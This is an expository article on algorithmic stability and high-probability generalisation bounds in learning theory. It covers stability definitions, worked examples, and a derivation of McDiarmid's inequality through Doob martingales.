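# Algorithmic stability and high-probability generalisation bounds

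## Generalisation error and bounds that hold with high probability

A learning algorithm is stable if replacing or removing one of its training examples changes its output only a little. Researchers in statistical learning theory use this property to prove generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The idea goes back to work on nearest-neighbour classifiers in the 1970s. Most current results start from the definition of uniform stability that Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) introduced in *Stability and Generalization*. An algorithm has uniform stability γ if changing any one training example changes the loss at any test point by at most γ.

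Most of these bounds hold with high probability, meaning they may fail with a small probability δ over the random draw of the sample. For more than twenty years, nobody knew exactly how fast such a bound must grow as δ shrinks. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) then gave an upper bound with no unnecessary factors, and *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) constructed a learning problem whose generalisation error matches that bound up to a constant.

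### The learning problem

A training sample S = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) consists of n examples drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution. In classification, each example is an input and its correct label. A learning algorithm A takes the sample and returns a model A_S. A loss function ℓ(A_S, z) measures how badly the model does on an example z, from 0 to a maximum of L. A loss that counts mistakes is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so L = 1.

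The true risk R(A_S) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution, with the model held fixed. The training risk R_S(A_S) is the average loss on the sample itself, (1/n) Σ ℓ(A_S, Zᵢ). The generalisation gap is the difference:

Gen(S) = R(A_S) − R_S(A_S).

Suppose an algorithm learns a spam filter from 100 labelled emails, and the filter gets 4 of them wrong, so its training risk is 0.04. If it would get 10% of future emails wrong, its true risk is 0.10 and the gap is 0.06. The owner knows only the training risk. Given a proof that the gap is at most 0.08, the owner could conclude that the true risk is at most 0.12 without collecting more emails. A different 100 emails would have produced a different filter with a different gap, so the gap, Gen(S), is random because the training set S is drawn at random.

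The gap measures only how far one can trust the training risk, so a model with a small gap can still be bad. For example, a spam filter that lets every message through is useless, but its error rate is nearly the same on old and new email.

### A fixed model and a chosen one

Suppose someone fixed the model f before seeing any data. The losses ℓ(f, Zᵢ) are then independent random numbers between 0 and L, each with mean R(f), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can stray:

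P( R(f) − R_S(f) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²/L²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ L √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where log is the natural logarithm. For L = 1 and δ = 0.05 the allowance is 0.12 with 100 examples and 0.012 with 10,000.

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative random variable Y exceeds a level c > 0 with probability at most E[Y]/c. Let Σ be the sum of the n deviations R(f) − ℓ(f, Zᵢ). For any λ > 0, Σ ≥ nt exactly when exp(λΣ) ≥ exp(λnt), so Markov's inequality bounds the probability of this event by exp(−λnt) · E[exp(λΣ)]. Because the losses are independent, the expectation splits into a product of n expectations, one per example. Each is at most exp(λ²L²/8), by a standard bound for variables with mean zero and range L. Choosing λ = 4t/L² completes the proof.

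The argument depends on the splitting step, which fails when f is A_S. Each loss ℓ(A_S, Zᵢ) depends on the whole sample through the model, so the expectation no longer factors. The model was also trained on Zᵢ, so its expected loss on Zᵢ need not equal its expected loss on a fresh example.

The bound for a fixed model can fail for a model picked as the best of many, even when all of them are useless. If 1,000 classifiers label every input by coin toss, and the correct labels are also coin tosses, every classifier has true error 0.50. On 100 training examples, the best of them will typically make about 34 mistakes. Its training error is then 0.34 and its gap is 0.16, which exceeds the bound of 0.12 for a fixed model at δ = 0.05. One-nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training point, is a more extreme example. Devroye and Wagner (1979) pointed out in *Distribution-Free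 Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates* that its training error is zero for continuously distributed inputs, whatever its true error, because each training point is its own nearest neighbour.

Testing the trained model on m new examples restores independence, because whether it errs on each one is like a separate toss of the same biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies with m in place of n. Devroye and Wagner objected on practical grounds that a statistician rarely has m spare labelled examples, and would have used any spare ones for training.

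### What the confidence parameter costs

A high-probability bound guarantees that, for every δ between 0 and 1, the gap Gen(S) is at most B(n, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample S. At δ = 0.05, the model's gap exceeds B(n, 0.05) for at most one draw in twenty, but the bound does not identify those draws.

A bound on the expected gap is easier to get. For a uniformly stable algorithm, the expected gap is at most γ in absolute value, and the proof takes a few lines. But because this bound averages over samples, the gap can still be large on some of them, and positive and negative gaps can cancel. A bound on the expected absolute gap rules out cancellation, but Markov's inequality then gives only |Gen(S)| ≤ E|Gen(S)| / δ with probability at least 1 − δ. With a bound on the mean square of the gap, Chebyshev's inequality improves the factor 1/δ to 1/√δ. Exponential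 arguments like Hoeffding's reduce it further, to log(1/δ) or its square root.

| Dependence on δ | δ = 0.05 | δ = 10⁻⁶ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/δ | 20 | 1,000,000 | 50,000-fold |
| 1/√δ | 4.5 | 1,000 | 224-fold |
| log(1/δ) | 3.0 | 13.8 | 4.6-fold |
| √log(1/δ) | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.1-fold |

A failure probability as small as one in a million can arise in practice. Someone who trains 50,000 variants of a model and wants the bound to hold for all of them at once, with 95% confidence, can give each variant a failure probability of δ = 0.05/50,000 = 10⁻⁶. Such a small δ loosens the bound only slightly if the dependence is logarithmic, but makes it worthless if the bound scales with 1/δ.

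For some algorithms, a sharper analysis than Markov's inequality cannot remove the factor 1/δ. In *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) studied a classical method for two-label classification. Its expected error is at most d/(n+1), where d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, measures the richness of the class of candidate classifiers. Markov's inequality turns this into a high-probability bound of d/((n+1)δ). Warmuth had conjectured in 2004 that the method always achieves a high-probability bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. They refuted the conjecture for almost every class of practical interest, including half-planes, by building versions of the algorithm that have optimal expected error but, with probability of order δ, have an error of order d/(nδ), for δ down to about d/n.

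The simplest construction by Aden-Ali and colleagues has 2n equally likely inputs, all with the correct label 0, and a training sample of n distinct inputs. They arrange the algorithm's choices so that at least one training sample in 2n + 1 leads it to label every unseen input 1. The resulting classifier is wrong on half of the inputs. With n = 1,000, this happens about once in 2,000 draws and adds about 1/(4n) = 0.00025 to the expected error. The loss in this example never exceeds 1, so a low expected error does not guarantee that large errors are extremely rare, even when the loss is bounded. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that their algorithm has none of the stability properties that other authors have used to obtain such a guarantee.

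One way to get around a bad tail without changing the algorithm is to split the sample into roughly log(1/δ) parts, train on each, and keep the best resulting classifier. In this setting, the error is then of order d·log(1/δ)/n. This bound multiplies d by log(1/δ), whereas the optimal bound only adds them. The guarantee also applies to the combined procedure, not to the original algorithm on its own.

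### From moments to tails

Markov's and Chebyshev's inequalities are two cases of a single bound. For p ≥ 1, the p-th moment norm of a random variable Y is ‖Y‖ₚ = (E|Y|ᵖ)^(1/p). Markov's inequality for |Y|ᵖ gives P(|Y| > s) ≤ (‖Y‖ₚ/s)ᵖ, and choosing s to make the right-hand side δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Y| ≤ δ^(−1/p) · ‖Y‖ₚ.

The factor in front of ‖Y‖ₚ is 1/δ at p = 1 and 1/√δ at p = 2. Raising p shrinks this factor, but the norm grows with p. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, take p = log(e/δ), which equals 1 + log(1/δ) and so never falls below 1. The factor is then exp(log(1/δ)/p), which is less than e for every δ. For example, δ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 4.0 and a factor of about 2.1, while δ = 10⁻⁶ gives p ≈ 14.8 and a factor of about 2.5. The remaining dependence on δ comes from the growth of ‖Y‖ₚ with p.

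So if ‖Y‖ₚ ≤ a√p + bp for all p ≥ 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|Y| ≤ e · ( a √log(e/δ) + b log(e/δ) ).

The square-root term is a sub-Gaussian tail, because the moment norms of a normal variable grow like √p. The plain logarithm term is a sub-exponential tail, because the moment norms of an exponential variable grow like p. Bousquet and colleagues also prove the converse, that a tail bound of this shape implies ‖Y‖ₚ ≤ 3a√p + 9bp, so the tail and moment bounds are equivalent up to constants.

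The optimal bound for uniform stability is of order γ log(1/δ) + L√(log(1/δ)/n). The first term comes from stability and has a sub-exponential tail, while the second comes from sampling and has a sub-Gaussian tail. With L = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and ignoring constants, the sampling term is 0.037. The stability term is 0.014 if γ = 0.001 and 0.14 if γ = 0.01, so which term is larger depends on the algorithm.

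Hoeffding's inequality shows how much is lost in converting a moment bound to a high-probability bound. Its moment form, a special case of a lemma that Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen use, is ‖R(f) − R_S(f)‖ₚ ≤ L√(p/(2n)) for a fixed model and p ≥ 2. Converting this to a high-probability bound gives e·L√(log(e/δ)/(2n)) for δ ≤ 1/e. The rate matches Hoeffding's original bound, but at δ = 0.05 the constant is about three times too large. Researchers accept that loss because norms satisfy the triangle inequality, ‖X + Y‖ₚ ≤ ‖X‖ₚ + ‖Y‖ₚ, however X and Y depend on each other. A proof can therefore split the generalisation gap into dependent terms, bound the norm of each and add the results. Combining tail bounds instead would require adding the failure probabilities of all the terms as well.

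### Two routes to a generalisation bound

The older way to deal with a model chosen from the data is to bound the gap for every model that the algorithm could have chosen. For the 1,000 coin-tossing classifiers, each gets a failure probability of δ/1,000, and Hoeffding's allowance rises from 0.12 to 0.22, enough to cover the observed 0.16. For infinite classes of classifiers, the logarithm of the count is replaced by the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and the gap is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). This approach, called uniform convergence, does not take the algorithm into account, and it gives no useful bound when the class is rich enough to fit any labels. Stability concerns only the model that the algorithm returns. The k-nearest-neighbour rule searches a class of infinite VC dimension, but each training point can influence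 its predictions only nearby, which is enough for a stability bound. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes stability as probably the only other technique in wide use. However, each algorithm has to be analysed separately, and, as Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) observe in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, the usual definitions cover every possible dataset, however unlikely, which can make them too strict.

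### Early results

The first stability arguments concerned the leave-one-out estimate, which is computed by removing one example, training on the rest, testing on the removed example, and averaging over all n choices. The estimate has almost no bias, but Lunts and Brailovsky noticed in 1967 that it can vary a great deal from sample to sample, and they connected this variance to the algorithm's sensitivity to small changes in the data. In their 1974 book, Vapnik and Chervonenkis used the same idea to bound the expected error of the algorithm now called the hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. They also asked whether a small leave-one-out error implies a small true error with high probability. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran and colleagues, 2020) finally answered this question for support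 vector machines on perfectly separable data.

Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, proved the first bound of this type for rules that label a point using only its k nearest training points. They showed that the mean-square difference between the true error and the leave-one-out estimate is at most a constant divided by n, the number of training points, for any distribution of the data. Chebyshev's inequality then gives a confidence interval. A year later, Devroye and Wagner improved this to a bound that falls exponentially in n. For one-nearest-neighbour classification of points in the plane, the probability that the estimate differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2exp(−nε²/18) + 6exp(−nε³/864).

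Which bound needs fewer examples depends on δ. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in the estimate at δ = 0.05, the Chebyshev bound needs about 12,500 examples and the exponential bound about 4.1 million. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the Chebyshev bound needs 625 million and the exponential bound 13.5 million.

Devroye and Wagner's proof relied on the geometry of nearest neighbours, in particular on how many points can share a nearest neighbour. In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff removed this dependence by combining uniform stability with a concentration inequality for general functions of independent variables. They obtained exponential bounds for regularised regression and soft-margin support vector machines.

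## Ways to define the stability of a learning algorithm

Every definition of stability compares the models that an algorithm returns on two nearly identical samples. Definitions differ in whether they replace or remove one example, whether they compare the losses at every test point or at one particular point, and whether they take the largest change or an average. One-nearest-neighbour classification is highly stable under one common definition and as unstable as possible under another.

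In the formulas below, Sⁱ is the sample S with Zᵢ replaced by Z′ᵢ, a new example drawn independently from the same distribution. S⁻ⁱ is S with Zᵢ removed, which leaves n − 1 examples.

### Uniform stability

An algorithm has replace-one uniform stability γ if

|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_Sⁱ, z)| ≤ γ

for every sample S, position i, replacement Z′ᵢ and test point z. The definition involves no averages, so γ does not depend on the data distribution. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, use this version.

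The original definition by Bousquet and Elisseeff removes an example instead: |ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_S⁻ⁱ, z)| ≤ γ for every S, i and z. Leave-one-out stability at γ implies replace-one stability at 2γ, because A_S and A_Sⁱ both have losses within γ of those of the same model, A_S⁻ⁱ:

|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_Sⁱ, z)| ≤ |ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_S⁻ⁱ, z)| + |ℓ(A_S⁻ⁱ, z) − ℓ(A_Sⁱ, z)| ≤ 2γ.

Stability under removing an example implies stability under replacing one, but the converse is false because an algorithm may treat samples of different sizes differently. For example, if an algorithm always predicts 0 when trained on an even number of examples and 1 when trained on an odd number, replacing an example changes nothing, but removing one reverses every prediction.

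Many algorithms return a vector of parameters w_S. Parameter stability, also called argument stability, requires ‖w_S − w_Sⁱ‖ ≤ α for every S, i and Z′ᵢ. If the loss changes by at most G per unit change in the parameters, the algorithm has uniform stability Gα. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) uses this step to prove that regularised minimisation is stable. Uniform stability does not imply parameter stability, since parameters that don't affect the loss can change by any amount.

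### Why the expected gap is at most γ

The proof that uniform stability γ gives |E[Gen(S)]| ≤ γ exchanges a training example with an independent copy.

1. The model A_S does not depend on Z′ᵢ, so Z′ᵢ can serve as a fresh test point, and E[R(A_S)] = E[ℓ(A_S, Z′ᵢ)].
2. Zᵢ and Z′ᵢ are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging them leaves every expectation unchanged. The exchange turns S into Sⁱ, which gives E[ℓ(A_S, Zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(A_Sⁱ, Z′ᵢ)].
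3. Averaging both equations over i and subtracting the second from the first gives E[Gen(S)] = (1/n) Σ E[ℓ(A_S, Z′ᵢ) − ℓ(A_Sⁱ, Z′ᵢ)].
4. Uniform stability puts every difference in this sum between −γ and γ, so the average also lies between −γ and γ.

The equation in step 3 holds exactly for any algorithm, stable or not. An algorithm is on-average stable if the right-hand side is at most γ in absolute value. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to the expected gap being at most γ in absolute value. Bousquet and Elisseeff used a single position i in their proof, so they had to assume that the order of the examples does not affect the algorithm's output. Averaging over all positions removes the need for that assumption.

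### Weaker notions

The notions below tolerate some large changes that uniform stability forbids. They all concern the change in loss

Δᵢ(z) = ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_Sⁱ, z).

**Hypothesis stability** requires E|Δᵢ(Z)| ≤ β for every i, where Z is a fresh test point, independent of S and Z′ᵢ. Pointwise hypothesis stability requires the same bound at the replaced example, E|Δᵢ(Zᵢ)| ≤ β. Bousquet and Elisseeff define both by removing an example rather than replacing it.

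**L_q stability** bounds the L_q norm of the change, ‖Δᵢ(Z)‖_q ≤ β_q. Setting q = 1 gives hypothesis stability and q = 2 gives L2 stability. A larger q gives more weight to rare, large changes. Feldman and Vondrak mention work by Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári and by Celisse and Guedj, who derived high-probability bounds from such high moments.

**Pointwise uniform stability** requires |Δᵢ(Zᵢ)| ≤ β for every S, i and Z′ᵢ. It keeps the maximum over samples but tests only on the replaced example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues study the leave-one-out version. The name can also refer to a bound that covers every test point but has a separate constant γᵢ for each position i.

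**Almost-everywhere stability** allows exceptions. Kutin and Niyogi (2013), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, a paper that dates from 2002, require that for every i

P( max over z of |Δᵢ(z)| > β ) ≤ η,

where the probability is over S and Z′ᵢ.

| Notion | Samples | Test point | Size of change | Implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter, α | all | none | largest parameter distance | replace-one uniform at Gα |
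| Leave-one-out uniform, γ | all | all | largest | replace-one uniform at 2γ |
| Replace-one uniform, γ | all | all | largest | every notion below |
| Almost-everywhere, (β, η) | all but a fraction η | all | largest | L_q and pointwise hypothesis, with an extra term in η |
| L_q, q > 1 | average | fresh | q-th moment norm | hypothesis |
| Hypothesis | average | fresh | mean absolute | small average change in true risk |
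| Pointwise uniform | all | replaced example | largest | pointwise hypothesis |
| Pointwise hypothesis | average | replaced example | mean absolute | on-average |
| On-average | average | new example Z′ᵢ | mean, with sign | small expected gap (equivalent) |

The notions cannot all be ranked from strongest to weakest. In particular, hypothesis stability does not imply on-average stability, because it tests the models on a point that neither was trained on.

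Even almost-everywhere stability can be too strict, since it still takes the maximum change in loss over all test points. Kutin and Niyogi describe an algorithm that learns a threshold for classifying numbers between 0 and 1. It places the threshold between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one, at a position that depends on the average of all the inputs. Almost any replacement of a training example moves the threshold slightly, and a test point between the old and new thresholds gets a different label. The largest change in loss is therefore 1 on nearly every sample, although a random test point rarely falls between the two thresholds.

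They introduced cross-validation stability to cover such algorithms. It tests only on the new example and requires P(|Δᵢ(Z′ᵢ)| > β) ≤ η. By the equation in step 3, the expected gap is at most β + ηL. A high-probability bound also needs a condition on the n − 1 examples that the two samples share.

### Four examples

The sample mean predicts every future value with the average of the training values. Here the values lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is squared loss. The constant predictor ignores its data. One-nearest-neighbour and the majority rule are classifiers under 0–1 loss, with labels decided by fair coin tosses. The majority rule predicts the more common training label for every input. For one-nearest-neighbour, the inputs are continuously distributed.

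| Algorithm | Uniform | Almost-everywhere | Hypothesis | On-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean, variance σ² | under 2/n | β under 2/n, η = 0 | under 2/n | 2σ²/n |
| Constant predictor | 0 | β = 0, η = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-nearest-neighbour | 1 | η at least 1/2 for any β < 1 | under 2/n | 1/2 |
| Majority of 101 labels | 1 | β = 0, η = 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

When the algorithm outputs the mean of n numbers between 0 and 1, replacing one number moves the mean by at most 1/n. This changes the squared loss by at most twice as much, so γ is at most 2/n. If the numbers have variance σ², the expected true risk is σ² + σ²/n and the expected training risk is σ² − σ²/n, so the expected gap is exactly 2σ²/n. Since σ² is at most 1/4, this gap is at most 1/(2n), a quarter of the bound from uniform stability.

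A constant predictor satisfies every definition of stability with constant γ = 0. Its generalisation gap still varies from sample to sample, so the optimal bound needs a sampling term even in this case.

For the one-nearest-neighbour rule, removing Zᵢ affects the prediction at a fresh test point only if Zᵢ was that point's nearest neighbour, which has probability 1/n by symmetry. Replacing Zᵢ at most doubles this probability. For a vote among the k nearest neighbours, the same argument gives k/n. Bousquet and Elisseeff quote a sharper bound by Devroye and Wagner, (4/n)√(k/2π), which for k = 100 is about 16/n instead of 100/n.

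The result is very different on the replaced example, Zᵢ. A model trained on Zᵢ always labels it correctly, while a model trained without it copies the label of another point and is wrong half the time. The on-average change is therefore 1/2, which equals the expected gap between a true error of 1/2 and a training error of zero. Hypothesis stability is still useful for this algorithm because it controls the leave-one-out estimate, and that estimate matters for rules that fit their training data exactly.

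Kutin and Niyogi show that error stability, which means that replacing one training point changes the true risk only slightly, is not enough either, even if it holds for every sample. They modify one-nearest-neighbour on the interval from 0 to 1 so that it copies the nearest training point's label only within a tiny distance d of that point and otherwise predicts 1. With uniformly distributed inputs, one replacement changes the true risk by at most 4d, which is 0.000004 when d = 10⁻⁶. The classifier makes no training errors, but if n = 1,000 and half of all labels are −1, its true error is at least 0.498.

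Under majority rule, if 51 of 101 labels are 1, replacing a single 1 with a 0 reverses the prediction everywhere, so γ = 1. If the labels are fair coin tosses, a random replacement reverses the prediction with probability 0.04. The L_q norm of the change is this probability raised to the power 1/q, which is 0.04 for q = 1, 0.20 for q = 2 and 0.72 for q = 10. High moments are therefore close to uniform stability. If 70% of labels in the population are 1, close votes are very rare and the probability of a reversal falls below 0.0005, but γ is still 1.

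### Why 0–1 loss is nearly all-or-nothing

Under 0–1 loss, replacing one training example changes a deterministic classifier's loss at a test point by either 0 or 1, so γ, the largest such change, is also 0 or 1. If γ < 1, no replacement ever changes a prediction. Since n replacements can turn any sample into any other, the algorithm must then return the same classifier for every sample, as Kutin and Niyogi note. A similar problem affects any algorithm that chooses from a fixed, finite list of models with different losses. Some pair of neighbouring samples must lead to different choices, so γ cannot shrink to zero as n grows, whatever the loss.

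Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem for classifiers that compute a real-valued score and predict its sign. They replace the 0–1 loss with one that is 1 for a score on the wrong side of zero, falls linearly as the score moves to the correct side, and reaches 0 at a chosen margin ρ. If removing one training example moves every score by at most β, the new loss changes by at most β/ρ. For example, a score change of 0.001 with ρ = 0.1 gives a leave-one-out stability of 0.01. The new loss is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so a bound on its true risk also bounds the classification error. But correct predictions with scores close to zero now count as partial errors in the training risk.

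### Randomised algorithms and differential privacy

The output of a randomised algorithm depends on both the sample and a random seed ω. Its stability can be averaged over seeds,

|E_ω ℓ(A_S(ω), z) − E_ω ℓ(A_Sⁱ(ω), z)| ≤ γ,

or hold for each seed separately, |ℓ(A_S(ω), z) − ℓ(A_Sⁱ(ω), z)| ≤ γ for every ω. Stability for each seed implies stability on average, but not the reverse. Suppose an algorithm draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and predicts 1 for every input if the share of 1s among the training labels exceeds U. It predicts 1 with probability equal to that share, which one replacement moves by at most 1/n. The expected 0–1 loss therefore has uniform stability 1/n. For any fixed U, however, the algorithm is a deterministic classifier that depends on its data, so γ = 1.

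As Feldman and Vondrak explain, averaged stability gives a high-probability bound only for the generalisation gap averaged over seeds. A bound for the model from a single run needs stability for every seed, or for all but a small fraction of them. This matters to someone who trains a model once and then deploys it.

Differential privacy limits how much a randomised algorithm's output can reveal about any one person's data. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two samples that differ in one example, the probability of any set of outputs under one sample is at most e^ε times its probability under the other. One such set is the outputs whose loss at z exceeds t. For a loss between 0 and 1, integrating the probability of this set over t from 0 to 1 gives the expected loss at z, so the expected loss under one sample is also at most e^ε times that under the other. The two expected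 losses therefore differ by at most e^ε − 1, which bounds the uniform stability of the expected loss and is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1. Feldman and Vondrak note that the argument still works if the individual predictions are private, even if the model is not. Uniform stability does not imply privacy, however, because a stable algorithm such as the sample mean usually gives a different exact output when one value changes, which no finite ε permits. Adding noise to the output of a uniformly stable algorithm can often make it private.

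### Swapping within a fixed population

In some problems the data are a random subset of a fixed list, so a replacement has to come from the rest of the list. Let S be a subset of m units chosen uniformly at random from N, and let f be any function of S. For i in S and j outside it, the swap sensitivity of f at S is

f(S with i exchanged for j) − f(S).

This measure of stability keeps its sign and depends on S, i and j. *Design-Based Finite-Sample Analysis for Regression Adjustment* (Song, 2026) applies it to randomised experiments. Each participant has one fixed outcome with treatment and another without it, and only the choice of who receives treatment is random. The usual estimate of the treatment effect is the treated group's mean outcome minus the control group's. For example, in a trial with 50 people in each group, person i is treated and would score 7 with treatment and 4 without,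 while person j is in the control group and would score 5 with treatment and 3 without. Swapping their groups changes the estimate by (5 − 7)/50 + (3 − 4)/50 = −0.06.

Unlike a replacement by a fresh draw, a swap can only introduce values that occur in the population. For the mean of m numbers between 0 and 1, the worst-case replace-one sensitivity is 1/m, but if all N numbers in the population lie between 0.4 and 0.6, no swap changes the mean by more than 0.2/m.

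The other difference is that a fresh example Z′ᵢ is independent of S, whereas j must lie outside S. The members of S also depend on each other. If S is 5 units drawn from 10, each unit is in S with probability 1/2, but once one unit is known to be in S, the probability for any other falls to 4/9. A swap still produces a uniformly random subset, so exchange arguments remain possible. But the first step of the expected-gap proof changes, because the expected loss on a random unit outside S equals the error on the unselected units, not on the whole population. Tail bounds for this setting also need a different martingale, built from averages of swaps.

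### Stability and learnability

Stability guarantees a small expected gap, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked whether successful learning also requires it. In their setting, a problem consists of a set of candidate models and a bounded loss. The problem is learnable if some algorithm's expected true risk approaches the lowest true risk in the set as n grows, at a rate that holds for every data distribution.

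For binary classification, a problem is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds, and minimising the training risk is then enough to learn it. This fails for more general losses. In one counterexample, a model is a vector of length at most 1, and each training example switches each coordinate on or off by a separate fair coin toss. The loss is the length of the vector, counting only the coordinates that are on. The zero vector is best because its loss is always zero. But if there are more than 2ⁿ coordinates, then with probability above 0.63 at least one of them is off in all n examples. The unit vector along that coordinate has zero training risk and a true risk of 1/2, so a method that only minimises training risk may choose it. Adding a penalty on the length of the vector makes the method stable and solves the problem.

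Their theorem states that a problem is learnable if and only if some stable algorithm comes close to minimising the training risk. For deterministic algorithms, the theorem uses a form of stability that averages |Δᵢ(z)| over the n positions but still takes the maximum over samples and test points. If randomised algorithms are allowed, it holds with uniform stability of the expected loss.

One direction follows from the expected-gap bound. The algorithm's true risk exceeds its training risk by at most γ on average. Its training risk is close to the minimum, so it cannot be much higher than the best model's training risk. The best model does not depend on the sample, so its training risk equals its true risk on average.

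For the other direction, any algorithm that solves the problem can be made stable by running it on a random subset of √n of the n training examples. Replacing one example matters only if the subset contains it, which has probability 1/√n, so the expected loss changes by at most L/√n. With n = 10,000, the new algorithm uses 100 examples and has uniform stability 0.01L. It also comes close to minimising the training risk, because the original algorithm works for every distribution, including the uniform distribution over the n training examples, and the true risk under that distribution is the training risk on S. However, the new algorithm learns more slowly, needing n² examples to do what the original did with n.

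The theorem guarantees that a stable algorithm exists for every learnable problem, but other algorithms can succeed without being stable. It also concerns only the expected risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues construct a problem in which any method that minimises the training risk has on-average stability of order 1/√n, yet with probability of the same order chooses a model whose true risk is 1 above the best. With 100 examples, this happens on about 7% of samples. Reducing that to less than one sample in a thousand takes about 640,000 examples. On-average stability alone therefore cannot give a bound that grows only logarithmically in 1/δ.

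## From replace-one sensitivity to a tail bound through bounded differences

Uniform stability γ keeps the expected generalisation gap between −γ and γ, so a high-probability bound needs only a limit on how far the gap Gen(S) strays from its mean. Hoeffding's inequality for sums does not apply, because the training losses all depend on the same model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* that stability proofs rely on McDiarmid's inequality instead. It applies to any function of independent examples, as long as replacing one example never changes the function's value by much.

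### Revealing the sample one example at a time

Let f(S) be any real-valued function of the sample, and let

M_t = E[ f(S) | Z₁, …, Z_t ]

be its expected value given the first t examples, with the other n − t still random. Then M₀ is the ordinary expectation of f(S), and M_n is f(S) itself. Given everything revealed so far, the expected next value of M equals its current value. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and one built in this way from a function is a Doob martingale. The per-step differences D_t = M_t − M_{t−1} add up to the total deviation:

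f(S) − E[f(S)] = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_n.

Suppose the training sample consists of three labels, each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, and f is the label that the majority rule predicts. Before the first label is revealed, M₀ = 1/2. If the first label is 1, the chance of a majority for 1 rises to 3/4. If the second is 0, the chance returns to 1/2, and the third label decides the outcome. The steps are then 1/4, −1/4 and either 1/2 or −1/2. If the first two labels agree, the third step is zero because the majority is already decided.

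The steps can depend on one another, as they do here, but each has mean zero given the earlier examples. The expected product of two different steps is therefore zero, so the variance of f(S) is the sum of the expected squares E[D_t²]. In the three-label example this sum is 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/8 = 1/4, the variance of a fair coin toss.

### How sensitivity limits each step

Suppose f has replace-one sensitivity c, meaning that replacing any one example in any sample changes f by at most c. Fix the first t − 1 examples, and let h(z) be the expected value of f when the t-th example is z and the later ones are random. Because the examples are independent, the later ones have the same distribution whatever z is. The difference h(z) − h(z′) is therefore an average of changes in f between samples that differ only in position t. Each change is at most c in absolute value, so all values of h lie in an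 interval of length c.

Since M_t = h(Z_t) and M_{t−1} is the mean of h(Z_t), the step D_t has mean zero and lies in an interval of length c. The interval's position may depend on the earlier examples, but c does not.

When examples depend on each other, changing one also changes the likely values of others. Zhang and colleagues draw a graph that links dependent examples. They show that if the graph is a tree, each step lies in an interval of length at most 2c, so the final bound on the deviation at most doubles.

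### From Hoeffding's lemma to McDiarmid's inequality

Hoeffding's lemma concerns a random variable X with mean zero that lies in an interval of length c. For every λ,

E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²c²/8).

Raginsky and Sason (2015), in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications*, give a short proof. Let ψ(λ) = log E[exp(λX)]. Then ψ(0) = 0, and ψ′(0) = 0 because X has mean zero. The second derivative ψ″(λ) is the variance of X under a new distribution, obtained by multiplying the probability of each value x by exp(λx) and rescaling the total to 1. The new distribution lies in the same interval, where no point is more than c/2 from the midpoint, so its variance is at most c²/4. Integrating twice gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²c²/8.

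The lemma applies to one step of the martingale at a time. Given the first n − 1 examples, the steps D₁ to D_{n−1} are fixed numbers, and the conditional expectation of exp(λD_n) is at most exp(λ²c²/8). This limit is a constant, so it comes out of the expectation and leaves the same problem with n − 1 steps. Repeating the argument n times gives

E[ exp(λ(f(S) − E[f(S)])) ] ≤ exp(nλ²c²/8).

Peeling off the steps in this way replaces the splitting step in the proof for a fixed model, which needed independent losses. Markov's inequality with λ = 4s/(nc²) then yields McDiarmid's inequality:

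P( f(S) − E[f(S)] ≥ s ) ≤ exp( −2s²/(nc²) ).

Equivalently, with probability at least 1 − δ, f(S) exceeds its mean by at most c√(n log(1/δ)/2). If each position i has its own sensitivity cᵢ, the sum of the cᵢ² replaces nc².

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality covers any martingale whose steps satisfy |D_t| ≤ d, whether or not it comes from a function of independent data. Each step then lies in an interval of length 2d, and the same proof gives

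P( M_n − M₀ ≥ s ) ≤ exp( −s²/(2nd²) ).

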